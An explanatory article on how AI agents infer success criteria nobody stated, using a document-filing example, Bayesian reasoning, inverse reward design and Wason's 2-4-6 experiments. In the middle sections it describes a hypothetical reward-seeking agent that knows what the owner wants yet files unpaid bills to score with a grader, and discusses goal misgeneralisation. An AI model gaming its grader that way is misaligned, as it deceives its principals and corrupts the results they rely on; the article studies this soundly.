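# How AI agents infer success criteria they were never told, and where the inference fails

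## What an unstated success criterion is

A success criterion is the condition a task's outcome must meet to count as a success. People who delegate a task rarely state the whole criterion. They give a short instruction, perhaps with an example or two, and leave the other person to infer the rest, which a colleague who knows the office can usually do. AI agents now have to make the same inference, and an agent that gets it wrong can do skilful work and still deliver a result nobody wanted.

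The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that carries out complex tasks, adapting as it goes, by using tools and acting on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. In a language-model agent, a large language model trained on large amounts of text makes the decisions. The model only produces text. A program around it, the agent harness, turns that text into actions such as opening or moving a file, and passes the results back. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats the model and harness together as "the agent".

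### Criterion and hypothesis

Suppose the owner of a small business asks an agent to go through an inbox of twenty scanned documents and "file the ones like these three". The three are an electricity bill, a phone bill and a printing firm's bill, all stamped "paid" and kept in a folder marked "Accountant". The agent concludes that bills belong in the folder. But the accountant needs proof of what the business has spent, so the folder should hold any document for something the business has already paid for, whether or not it is a bill.

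Both rules fit the three examples perfectly. They part on documents that the agent has yet to sort.

| Document in the inbox | The agent's rule: "it is a bill" | The true rule: "the business has paid for it" |
|---|---|---|
| Water bill, stamped "paid" | file | file |
| Water bill, unpaid | file | leave |
| Receipt for a train ticket | leave | file |
| Staff holiday rota | leave | leave |

R is the true criterion, and H is the agent's hypothesis, its current guess at R. Each is a function that takes an outcome and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The outcome is the state of the world when the agent stops, which here is the contents of the folder. R returns 1 only if the folder holds every paid-for document and nothing else, so a rule for single documents is enough to determine the criterion for the whole job. The agent's closing message is not part of the outcome. Anthropic makes the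 same distinction for an agent that books flights, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it made one. Most real tasks have several conditions, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, write each requirement as its own pass-or-fail function and count the outcome as a success only when all of them return 1.

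The agent's rule about bills is a proxy for the true rule, R. It matches R in familiar cases but differs from it in others. If every bill that reached the business were already paid, and the business never bought anything without a bill, the two rules would always give the same result and the agent's mistake would do no harm.

Examples alone cannot single out R. The twenty documents still to sort can be divided into "file" and "leave" in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million, and all of them are compatible with the three examples in the folder. Nearly all are rules that no person would consider, such as filing the rota and the unpaid water bill and leaving everything else. To exclude them, the agent needs either further evidence or an existing preference for some kinds of rule over others.

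Where R comes from is less settled than the notation suggests. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, place it in the person, so a robot should recover what people actually want it to do. Liu and colleagues place it in the task, which can impose requirements that the user has not yet noticed. The two views give different answers if the business owner also believes that the accountant wants bills. An agent that recovered the owner's belief exactly would file the unpaid bills, and the owner would be content for a while, but the accounts would be wrong. The views mostly agree if we say that the owner wants correct accounts more than any particular documents, which seems right for practical work. R may still be undefined for some documents, such as a receipt for something the business later returned, if nobody has yet thought about them and decided.

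### What the agent has to go on

Evidence is anything the agent can observe that would be more likely if one candidate criterion were true than if another were. The instruction is the most obvious evidence, but not all of it. Jeon and colleagues treat even a reward function that a designer writes out in full as one source of information about what the designer wants. Ordinary instructions leave far more open. A request for documents "like these three" makes likeness the test without saying in what respect the documents must be alike. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging agents on requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of a person at a medical appointment who asks for "Do Not Disturb" but may still need calls from emergency contacts to come through. Silencing the phone, as the literal reading requires, is only part of the right answer.

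Examples come next, followed by feedback on the agent's own attempts. The owner may drag a document back out of the folder, choose between two drafts, type "no", or switch the agent off halfway through. Jeon and colleagues count all of these as evidence, including switching the agent off, because the owner could have let it continue.

Records and objects can also be evidence of what someone wants. A bank statement shows which bills the business has paid. If last year's accountant folder contains train receipts, that is strong evidence against the rule about bills. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a row of shoes at a front door. Someone must have lined them up, so the row is evidence that somebody in the house wants them that way. In the most extreme case, the agent gets no instruction at all. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) built a set of small games in which the agent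 isn't told the objective and has to work out what counts as winning from the screen and the effects of its moves.

How much should any one observation count? Jeon and colleagues propose treating whatever a person does as a choice among options, on the assumption that people tend to choose what scores well by the criterion they have in mind. If *r*(*c*) is the score that a candidate criterion *r* gives to the result of option *c*, then

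$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose the agent shows the owner two versions of the folder, one with a paid water bill added and one with an unpaid bill added, and the owner prefers the version with the paid bill. Score a version 1 if the added document belongs and 0 if it does not. Under H both versions score 1, so the owner would have picked either with probability one half. Under R only the paid bill scores, and with β set at 2 the owner would pick it about 88% of the time. An agent that started out thinking H and R equally likely should now put R at about 64%. Even with a perfectly reliable owner it could get no further than two thirds from this one choice, because a person who had H in mind might have picked the same version by chance.

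Under the formula, the inference also depends on what the person could have done instead. If the owner passed over unpaid bills in the same pile to pick the three examples, the examples favour R. If the owner just took the three nearest to hand, they favour neither rule. An agent usually cannot see the pile, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about the available options can make the inference worse.

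Sometimes an agent has no evidence from which to infer a criterion. Anthropic describes a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computing tasks. A task may ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check for it in one particular place. An agent that saves the script elsewhere fails through no fault of its own. Anthropic advises repairing such tasks until two experts would independently reach the same verdict on any attempt. Liu and colleagues deliberately leave requirements out of the instruction, but they make sure that the agent can discover each one from the project's code, records or behaviour. Without that guarantee, a failure is weak evidence of how well the agent infers requirements.

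A result confirms a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts it, and falsifies the hypothesis when it is a result the hypothesis rules out. "Confirm" is weaker here than in everyday speech, where it suggests proof. If the agent files the paid water bill and the owner leaves it there, H is confirmed, but R predicted the same result. Now suppose the agent files the unpaid bill and the owner drags it out. H ruled that out, so unless the owner moved the bill by mistake, this one result is enough to show that H is not R. The agent can keep getting confirmations for as long as it handles only documents on which the two rules agree.

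### Reward and graders

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outputs its developers want and penalising the ones they do not. The reward is a score, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

The grader is whatever produces the score. In Anthropic's account, it may be code, another model or a person. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use the word only for automated processes, but they extend it beyond training to include the scoring of a model under test and monitors that watch a model in use.

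A grader applies its own criterion, which may differ from R. A developer who wants to train filing agents cheaply might write a grader that gives a point for every document in the folder with the word "bill" on it. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of error goal misspecification, meaning that the developer's written objective is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. Reward is also different from the feedback an agent gets on the job. When the owner drags a document out of the folder, the agent may read about the change and revise its judgment, but its parameters normally stay the same.

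### Two things called inferring a goal

That difference matters because people use "inferring a goal" for two processes. In the filing case, the agent makes a guess while it works. It can put the guess into words ("I am filing the bills"), test it on an ambiguous document and drop it if the owner objects. When the agent gets a new inbox and a new instruction, it has to guess again.

Training can also leave an agent with a goal that nobody, including the agent, ever proposed as a guess. Suppose developers train a filing agent on thousands of inboxes in which every purchase came with a bill and the business has paid every bill. The grader applies R without error. A network that files bills and a network that files paid-for documents earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's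 parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in leanings and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. If training produces the network that files bills, and that network goes on filing them competently in an office full of unpaid ones, the result is goal misgeneralisation.

This is a loose use of the word "goal". Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour amounts to performing a task well in some setting. They do not require the model to represent the goal internally or to "desire" it, and they note that several goals may fit the same behaviour. So the network may not contain a stated goal that the owner could dispute. Telling the agent about the accountant might still change what it does. If it doesn't, the developers have to train it again.

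The border between a guess and a disposition is not sharp. Shah and colleagues discuss a language model that picks up a pattern from ten worked examples in its prompt. Like a guess, the pattern lasts only as long as the prompt, because no parameters change. But the model need never state the pattern or treat it as open to doubt, which makes it resemble a disposition. Dispositions also influence guesses, so an agent whose training was full of bills will probably think of bills first.

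### A wrong guess and a wrong aim

An agent that files an unpaid bill may have the wrong hypothesis. It may also have the right one and file the bill anyway. Imagine an agent whose notes record, correctly, that the accountant only wants documents for things already paid for. It then files every bill in the inbox because it expects a grader to award a point for each. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. (Earning a high reward is not enough to qualify, since a model can do that without any notion of reward.)

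A reward-seeking agent also makes guesses about the grader, which can be wrong. Højmark and colleagues set such errors aside because any model can be mistaken about its target, whatever the target is. An agent can have the right goal and a wrong belief about what would satisfy it, or the reverse.

The two agents need different corrections. An agent that means to serve the owner but wrongly believes the owner wants bills only needs better information. An agent that is trying to satisfy a grader already has that information, so providing it won't help. More knowledge can even do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a separate measure of how good each outcome would be. Improving the world model should make the agent less likely to act incompetently in unfamiliar situations, but if the measure is skewed,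 it also lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, a filing agent with a fixed preference for bills will find more unpaid bills to file if it gets better at recognizing them.

Failing to meet a criterion is different from failing to infer it. An agent can know that it should file only paid-for documents, try to do so, and still misread a faint stamp.

If the business has paid every bill in the inbox and every payment has its bill, the agent with the right guess, the agent with the wrong guess and the agent trying to satisfy the grader all fill the folder in the same way. Højmark and colleagues similarly point out that models that follow their developers' intentions and models that follow the grader produce identical outputs as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. An unpaid bill would separate the agent with the right guess from the other two. To tell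 those two apart, the owner would have to explain the rule and see which one stops making the mistake.

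## How an agent arrives at its first guess

Which guess an agent makes first depends on how plausible it found each candidate criterion beforehand and on how well each candidate accounts for what it has since seen. Bayes' rule combines the two. For evidence *D* and a candidate criterion *H*,

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(D \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

*P*(*H*), the prior, is the agent's degree of belief in *H* before it sees the evidence. *P*(*D* | *H*), the likelihood, is the chance of seeing this evidence if *H* were the true criterion. The sum runs over every candidate the agent considers, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. In the owner's choice between two versions of the folder, the priors were equal, so the agent's 64% was 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5). With only two candidates, it is easier to work in odds, multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods.

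An agent can guess without doing this calculation, and a language model that reads three examples and writes "these are bills" almost certainly doesn't do it explicitly. The rule is still useful as a standard because it gives the guess that the evidence supports under stated assumptions. When an agent guesses wrong, we can ask which assumption was at fault.

### Why narrow guesses gain so fast

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied the problem with a number game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The learner sees a few numbers that the program accepts and judges which others it would accept. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, assumes that each example is a random draw from the numbers that satisfy the rule. If a rule *H* admits |*H*| numbers, each has a chance of 1/|*H*| of coming up, and *n* independent examples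 have the likelihood

$$P(D \mid H) = \left(\frac{1}{|H|}\right)^{n}$$

provided that they all fit *H*. If even one of them does not, the likelihood is zero. Tenenbaum calls the consequence the size principle: among the rules that fit, narrower ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 are all even and all powers of two, but four even numbers drawn at random would be unlikely to all be powers of two. There are fifty even numbers up to 100 and only six powers of two from 2 to 64. If the examples are random draws from the numbers that fit the rule, each is 50/6 times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", and the four together are about 4,800 times as likely.

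In a small study by Tenenbaum, people behaved much as the formula predicts. Eight volunteers rated how likely various numbers were to belong. After the single example 16, they gave most numbers middling ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers similar to 16 in size or arithmetic properties. After all four examples, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. The Bayesian model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that always chose the narrowest rule.

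The same arithmetic applies to triples of numbers. Suppose the agent has to find a rule about three whole numbers from 1 to 100 and knows only that 2-4-6 satisfies it. The table lists some rules that fit, with the number of triples each allows and its likelihood relative to the widest rule's.

| Candidate rule | Triples it admits | Likelihood relative to "any rising triple" |
|---|---|---|
| 2-4-6 and nothing else | 1 | 161,700 |
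| Even numbers rising by two | 48 | about 3,400 |
| Any numbers rising by two | 96 | about 1,700 |
| Numbers rising in equal steps | 2,450 | 66 |
| Rising even numbers | 19,600 | about 8 |
| Any rising triple | 161,700 | 1 |

One example favours "even numbers rising by two" over "any rising triple" by about 3,400 to 1. An agent that first thought the wide rule a hundred times more plausible should still prefer the narrow one, by about 34 to 1. This preference is not a bias, because the narrow guess will seldom be wrong if the example really is a random draw. "Any rising triple" would produce three even numbers rising by two only about once in 3,400 draws.

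### How the example came about

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the triple 2-4-6 as an example of his rule, which was "three increasing numbers". He chose the triple because it suggests narrower rules than his.

An experimenter who would show 2-4-6 whichever of the two rules were true removes the narrower rule's advantage. The example is then certain under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's beliefs should not change. The same holds if someone picks a triple without regard to the rule and then checks whether it fits. Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* makes this point about learners who choose objects themselves and ask a teacher to label them. Examples chosen independently of the rule can eliminate candidates, but they give no extra support to the narrow ones that survive. So when an agent favors "even numbers rising by two" by 3,400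 to 1, its logic may be sound, but it started with a wrong assumption about how the example was chosen.

Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens tested whether people draw this distinction in *When Participants Are Not Misled They Are Not so Bad After All*. Half of their 58 students got the standard task, in which the experimenter offers 2-4-6 as an example. The other half first played with an on-screen "jackpot" that generated random triples. After explaining the task, the experimenter asked them to spin once more, with the result rigged to be 2-4-6, and told them whether it fitted the rule. Both groups had the same triple and the same rule to find, but only the first had reason to think that somebody had picked the triple for them. In that group, 24% named the right rule at their first attempt, compared with 55% of the jackpot group.

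Van der Henst and colleagues explain the gap by the conventions of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker has chosen a helpful example. This is close to the size principle, since a helpful speaker would be unlikely to illustrate "increasing numbers" with 2-4-6. But these conventions can't fully explain the gap, because nearly half of the jackpot group still got the rule wrong at first. 2-4-6 therefore seems to bring even numbers to mind regardless of its source.

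Real evidence usually falls somewhere between a random sample and an arbitrary one. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, model a learner who thinks that an example comes from the rule with probability θ and otherwise turns up regardless of it. If *X* is the set of all possible items, an example that fits *H* then has the likelihood

$$\frac{1-\theta}{|X|} + \frac{\theta}{|H|}$$

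In their two experiments, most people generalised as if they assumed some such mixture, but differed widely in how much weight they gave each part. So two people (or agents) can draw different conclusions from the same examples without either reasoning badly.

How much a suspicious agent should discount its evidence depends on how it suspects the evidence was produced. There are a million ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100. Suppose the agent puts only a 1% chance on 2-4-6 having come from the rule, and 99% on a machine that picks triples at random. The formula still favours "even numbers rising by two" by about 200 to 1, because the machine would hardly ever produce 2-4-6 and a narrow rule would produce it far more often. But if the agent puts a 50% chance on an experimenter who shows 2-4-6 whatever the rule is, the advantage falls to 1.02 to 1. General caution about the data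 does little here, so the agent has to think of the particular process that produced them.

In the filing case, suppose sixty documents belong in the accountant's folder and thirty of them are bills. If the owner's three examples were a random sample of the sixty, "paid bills" would beat "anything paid for" by 2³, or 8 to 1. If the owner took the three nearest to hand, that advantage disappears.

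### What behaviour leaves open

An agent can also learn by watching someone's behaviour and working out the reward function behind it. This problem is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identify the central obstacle as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal.

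Suppose the agent watches the owner file by hand for a month in which every purchase came with a bill and every bill was paid. A reward of one point per paid-for document explains the owner's behaviour. So does a reward of two points, but this difference is harmless because doubling every score changes no decision. A reward of one point per bill explains the month equally well but would lead to different filing later. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell proposed preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb for choosing among the candidates, and the behaviour alone does not determine which one is correct.

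Observing the person in more varied situations helps an agent infer the rule about bills. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that for one standard model of slightly random behaviour, an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, after seeing the same person act in sufficiently different environments. A month in which some bills are unpaid would provide some of that variation.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that more observation cannot solve. People pursue their aims imperfectly, so what they do depends on both what they want and how they try to get it. The paper represents the second part as a planner *p*, a function that takes a reward function *r* and returns a policy π, which is a complete account of what the person does in every situation. The observer sees π and looks for a planner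 and a reward function that satisfy *p*(*r*) = π. For any policy π, every reward function has a planner that satisfies this equation, namely the one that ignores the reward and always returns π.

Suppose the owner files correctly all week, but on Friday afternoons an unpaid bill or two ends up in the folder. The owner may want correct accounts but get careless by Friday. The owner may also plan flawlessly and want unpaid bills in the folder only on Fridays, or want the accounts to be wrong but plan so badly that they nearly always come out right. All three explanations predict the same filing, however long the agent watches.

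Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the last two, silly as they may seem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For the flawless owner, the reward can be 1 for whatever the owner does and 0 for anything else, while the planner takes the highest-scoring action. Given a description of the behaviour, both take only a few more lines of code, so this pair is about as simple as any pair that fits. The perverse owner takes hardly more code than the sensible one, since the program only needs a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner to cancel it. The careless owner takes more code to describe, because the program has to specify when the carelessness occurs and how severe it is.

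The result is open to some doubt because it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no settled definition. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. Even so, they show that if the agent assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function consistent with everything it has seen would make its shortfall at least half the largest possible. Asking the owner doesn't solve this in principle, because an answer is also behaviour, and the agent must still decide how far to take it at face value.

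People nevertheless infer one another's wishes fairly well, and their inferences tend to agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a slip, and that nobody can derive those assumptions from observation alone. An agent needs such assumptions too. Jeon and colleagues build one into their formula for human choices, which has a reliability parameter β. They assume that people make mistakes at random, and that the worse a mistake is, the less often people make it. This is a sensible start, but it fails for the owner who makes the same error every Friday. An agent that expects only random slips will eventually conclude that the owner wants the error.

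### Treating a stated objective as evidence

An agent may still have to infer what a person wants after the person writes the objective down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward function as evidence too, and interprets it in light of the situations its designer had in mind.

In one example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She expects the robot to encounter only dirt paths and lawns, so she tests her reward function on a map with nothing else. The robot is then used in a place with lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward function contains no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight into it.

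Inverse reward design has the robot reason back from what Alice wrote to what she meant. A path ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps it takes on each kind of ground, and its reward is the weighted sum *w*ᵀφ(ξ). Write *w̃* for the weights Alice wrote down, *w*\* for the weights that would capture what she wants, and *M̃* for the map she tested on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a given set of weights the better the resulting behaviour serves her real aims on that map:

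$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here φ̃ stands for the average features of the paths that a robot following *w̃* would take on *M̃*, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round, so that for any candidate *w*,

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

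The term *Z̃*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over all the weights Alice could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave every path a high score would seem likely whatever she wrote. The weights she could have written but didn't therefore affect the inference, just as the documents the owner passed over did in the filing case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary speech, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

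The test map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, which cancels whatever weight a candidate reward function gives to lava. Reward functions that differ only in whether they penalise, ignore or reward lava therefore predict the same behaviour on Alice's map, and the calculation leaves their relative plausibility unchanged. The robot learns a good deal about dirt and grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

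What should it do with that knowledge? Suppose the direct route takes five steps, one of them across lava, and the way round takes nine. Each step costs one point. The robot considers three weights for lava, +10, 0 and −10, and finds them equally likely. On average lava is worth nothing, so the direct route has an expected score of −5 against −9 for the detour, and a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. Averaging throws away the very uncertainty that the inference produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a set of plausible weights *w*ᵢ and choose the path whose worst score is best:

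$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{i}\ w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

The direct route scores −15 at worst. The detour scores −9 in every case, so the robot goes round.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this cautious robot ran into lava far less often than a literal one on test maps that were 5% lava. It also did better in a version with two sensors that had always agreed during testing but now disagreed about lava, which one registered as target and the other as grass. Alice's weights might have been based on either sensor, so the robot headed for a target that both recognised. In the hardest version, the terrain first passed through a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, and every method did worse.

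The approach makes several assumptions that a real task may break. The robot has to know which environment the designer had in mind. The designer has to have written a decent reward for that environment, with random rather than systematic errors, and the careless owner violates this assumption. The true reward, or something close to it, also has to be among the candidates. *Inverse Reward Design* restricts the candidates to weighted sums of given features. As an example of failure, it describes a robot that perceives terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of those would express what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the rewards a designer might want can differ from the rewards a designer might write, which gives some freedom, but the robot still needs a prior over the rewards the designer might want.

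Caution also has a drawback, because the robot would have avoided the unfamiliar ground even if it had been a heap of gold. The worst-case rule also needs a baseline for judging what counts as bad, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of baseline made a substantial difference. They expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by going back to the designer with questions.

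The same reasoning applies to instructions in words. Suppose the owner told the agent to "file the bills" while looking at a pile in which every bill was paid. Adding "paid" would have made no difference for that pile, so leaving it out is no evidence that the owner wants unpaid bills filed too. A cautious agent would file only the paid bills, which both readings include. It would also leave out the train receipts, so the accounts would be incomplete.

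### What the agent already knows

These calculations all need a list of candidates and a prior for each, which the size principle cannot supply. Used alone, the principle gives absurd results. The best-scoring rule in the table of triples is "2-4-6 and nothing else". In the number game, "powers of two except 4 and 32" fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 and is narrower than "powers of two", so those four examples are about five times as likely under it. People avoid these results because they never seriously consider such rules.

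Familiar patterns narrow down the possible rules. The numbers from 1 to 100 have about 10³⁰ subsets, any of which could be the rule. Tenenbaum's model considers only 5,083 rules, made up of some mathematical properties, such as being odd, prime or a multiple of ten, and all the unbroken runs of numbers, such as 16 to 23. With a list that short, four examples can be enough to identify the rule. If all 10³⁰ subsets were equally likely at the start, the same examples would not help the agent judge which other numbers fit. For every remaining rule that includes a given unseen number, another differs only in leaving that number out, and the size principle always makes the smaller set more likely.

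Researchers are still studying where the list should come from. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) generate candidates from a small language of logical rules, so a learner can guess only what its language can express. They find that the model's predictions agree well with human judgments. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) trains a neural network to copy Tenenbaum's model, then adjusts it to people's answers on 255 sets of numbers to find out what the hand-written model misses.

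Context changes the prior too. In a second experiment, Van der Henst and colleagues told some students about a new car salesman whose sales over three months had to follow a rule set by his employer. He sold 2 cars, then 4, then 6, and the employer was satisfied. The numbers and the hidden rule were the same as ever, but 29.3% of these students found it, against 3.2% of those who got the plain puzzle. "Increasing" is the first thing that comes to mind about sales. As the answer to a psychologist's puzzle it looks too easy. (The plain puzzle went much better in the first experiment, under a different procedure, so the gap matters more here than the levels.)

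Language models have their own expectations in the same game. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that the models they tested relied more on mathematical rules than people did, whereas people switched easily between rules and numerical closeness. People could also generalise from a single example, while the models needed more. Newer models may well do better. But anyone who gives an agent three examples is relying on it to see the same similarities a person would. That depends on the agent's prior, and the examples don't ensure that its prior matches a person's.

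An agent that starts from the wrong familiar pattern can still reach the right criterion if it gave that criterion some probability, even a low one. Sometimes a single result that rules out the favourite is enough. If the agent gave the right criterion a prior of zero, no evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. The agent then grows increasingly confident in whichever wrong candidate fits best, as a language model may when it mistakes an unfamiliar game for one it knows. An agent that guessed "even numbers rising by two" from 2-4-6 has to drop that guess when it learns that 1-2-10 also satisfies the hidden rule. If it has never considered "any rising triple", it may move on to "the third number is at least the sum of the first two", which fits both triples and is still wrong.

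## How people search for a hidden rule

An agent that guesses "even numbers rising by two" must give up that guess on learning that 1-2-10 satisfies the hidden rule, but someone first has to think of trying 1-2-10. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested whether intelligent young adults would, without prompting, try triples that could disprove their guesses. Most did not, at least at first, and psychologists still disagree about why and are looking for ways to help people do it.

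### Wason's experiment

Wason tested 29 psychology students individually. Each learned that 2-4-6 conformed to a simple rule about the relation between three numbers, whatever their size. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other triples and their reason for choosing each one. The experimenter said only whether each triple conformed. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

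Students were to announce a rule once they felt highly confident of it. If it was wrong, the experimenter told them so and they carried on until they found the right one, gave up or passed 45 minutes. (In Wason's four-card selection task, which *DeliData* (2021) uses to study group discussion, people already know the rule and choose which of four cards to turn over to test it.)

One 19-year-old student worked through ten triples. The experimenter answered "yes" to all of them except 12-8-4.

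| Triples she proposed | Her reasons | The rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24, 1-3-5 | Adding two; even numbers in order | Start anywhere and add two each time |
| 2-6-10, 1-50-99 | The middle number is the average of the others | The middle number is the average of the others |
| 3-10-17, 0-3-6 | Adding the same number each time | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount |
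| 12-8-4 | Subtracting the same number each time | Add the same number each time |
| 1-4-9 | Any three numbers in order of size | Any three numbers in order of size |

Her fourth triple, 1-3-5, was useful because it showed that the numbers need not be even. But her next three announcements were all versions of one rule, that the numbers rise or fall in equal steps. The four triples she proposed before the first two of these announcements all rose in equal steps, so they fit both her rule and the true one and were bound to get a "yes". The "no" to 12-8-4 showed that the numbers had to rise, but not whether the steps had to be equal. To rule out that requirement, she needed a triple with unequal steps that still got a "yes". She found the rule after trying her first such triple, 1-4-9.

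Another student announced the equal-steps rule twice in different words and gave up after 45 minutes. Wason suspected that such students believed they had changed the rule when they had only reworded it. He compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a spell's failure on the magician's pronunciation.

Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which gives a version of the task to language models, reports that 21 of the students had found the rule by the end. Hearing that they were wrong helped. Of the 13 students who made just one wrong announcement, ten got the rule right at their next attempt and three made no further announcement. But students did not always give up a rule when the experimenter rejected it. In 16 of 31 cases, the triple they proposed straight afterwards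 still fitted the rejected rule.

The six people who got the rule right on their first try proposed eight triples on average before announcing it, compared with fewer than four for the 22 who got it wrong. They were also told "no" for a larger share of their triples (21% against 4%).

### What the ratio measures

Wason's best-known figures are the ratios of triples that conflicted with a student's written reasons to triples that agreed with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong.

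Later writers often treat this as a ratio of negative tests to positive tests. A positive test is a trial that should succeed if the current hypothesis is right, such as proposing 8-10-12 to test "even numbers rising by two". A negative test, such as 1-2-10, should fail if the hypothesis is right. Wason's measure only approximates that ratio, because he compared each triple with every reason the student had offered so far, including abandoned ones. One of the six successful students first wrote "even numbers increasing in two's" and later proposed 8-54-98 as an example of ascending even numbers. That triple conflicts with her old reason but fits her new one. All nine of her triples fitted the reasons she wrote beside them. She succeeded by moving quickly from one hypothesis to the next, and it isn't clear that she expected any of her triples to fail.

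In 1962 the psychologist N. E. Wetherick made the broader objection that a test can fit the hypothesis without being an attempt to confirm it. Someone who proposes 8-10-12 may be hoping for a "yes" or may be checking whether the hypothesis is wrong. One of Wason's students announced the rule "numbers which add up to twelve". If that had been the true rule, 8-10-12 would have got a "no" and falsified "even numbers rising by two".

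Wason maintained that people were failing to test their hypotheses properly, and in later work he asked participants how they could find out if their rule was wrong. Most said they would keep proposing triples that fitted it and wait for one to fail, and few thought of proposing triples that broke it. These answers support Wetherick's view of people's motives, since participants were apparently willing to discover a mistake, but they also support Wason's criticism of their method, which could never have exposed the mistakes they were making.

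"Confirmation bias" generally means favouring one's current hypothesis when seeking or reading evidence. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson notes that the term usually refers to selecting or using evidence one-sidedly without realising it. A high share of positive tests may lead to this bias but isn't proof of it, and Klayman and Ha showed that positive testing is often a sensible policy.

### Telling people to look for failures

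*When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, reviews several attempts to help people find a hidden rule by having them try to break their own. In 1980, Tweney and colleagues told people doing the 2-4-6 task to seek disconfirmation. They proposed more triples meant to disprove their rule, but were no better at finding the hidden one. Teaching people to keep several hypotheses in mind didn't help either.

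Similar instructions to disconfirm worked for Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*. They attribute the difference to one change in procedure: participants didn't learn whether a guess was right until the experiment was over. In Wason's version, people are told whether an announced rule is right, so they can test a rule by announcing it, with little penalty if it is wrong. Without that feedback, they have to rely on their own triples, and it matters more how they choose them. Wason himself remarked that in real life no authority tells us whether our inferences are right. Gorman, Gorman and colleagues (1984), in *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving*, also found that a disconfirming strategy helped both groups and individuals.

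The advice works less well on harder problems. In 1977, Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney built a simulated research environment in which people tried to discover what governed the motion of particles on a computer screen. Participants tended to choose experiments that could not test the alternatives to their hypothesis, but they usually gave up the hypothesis when a result plainly contradicted it.

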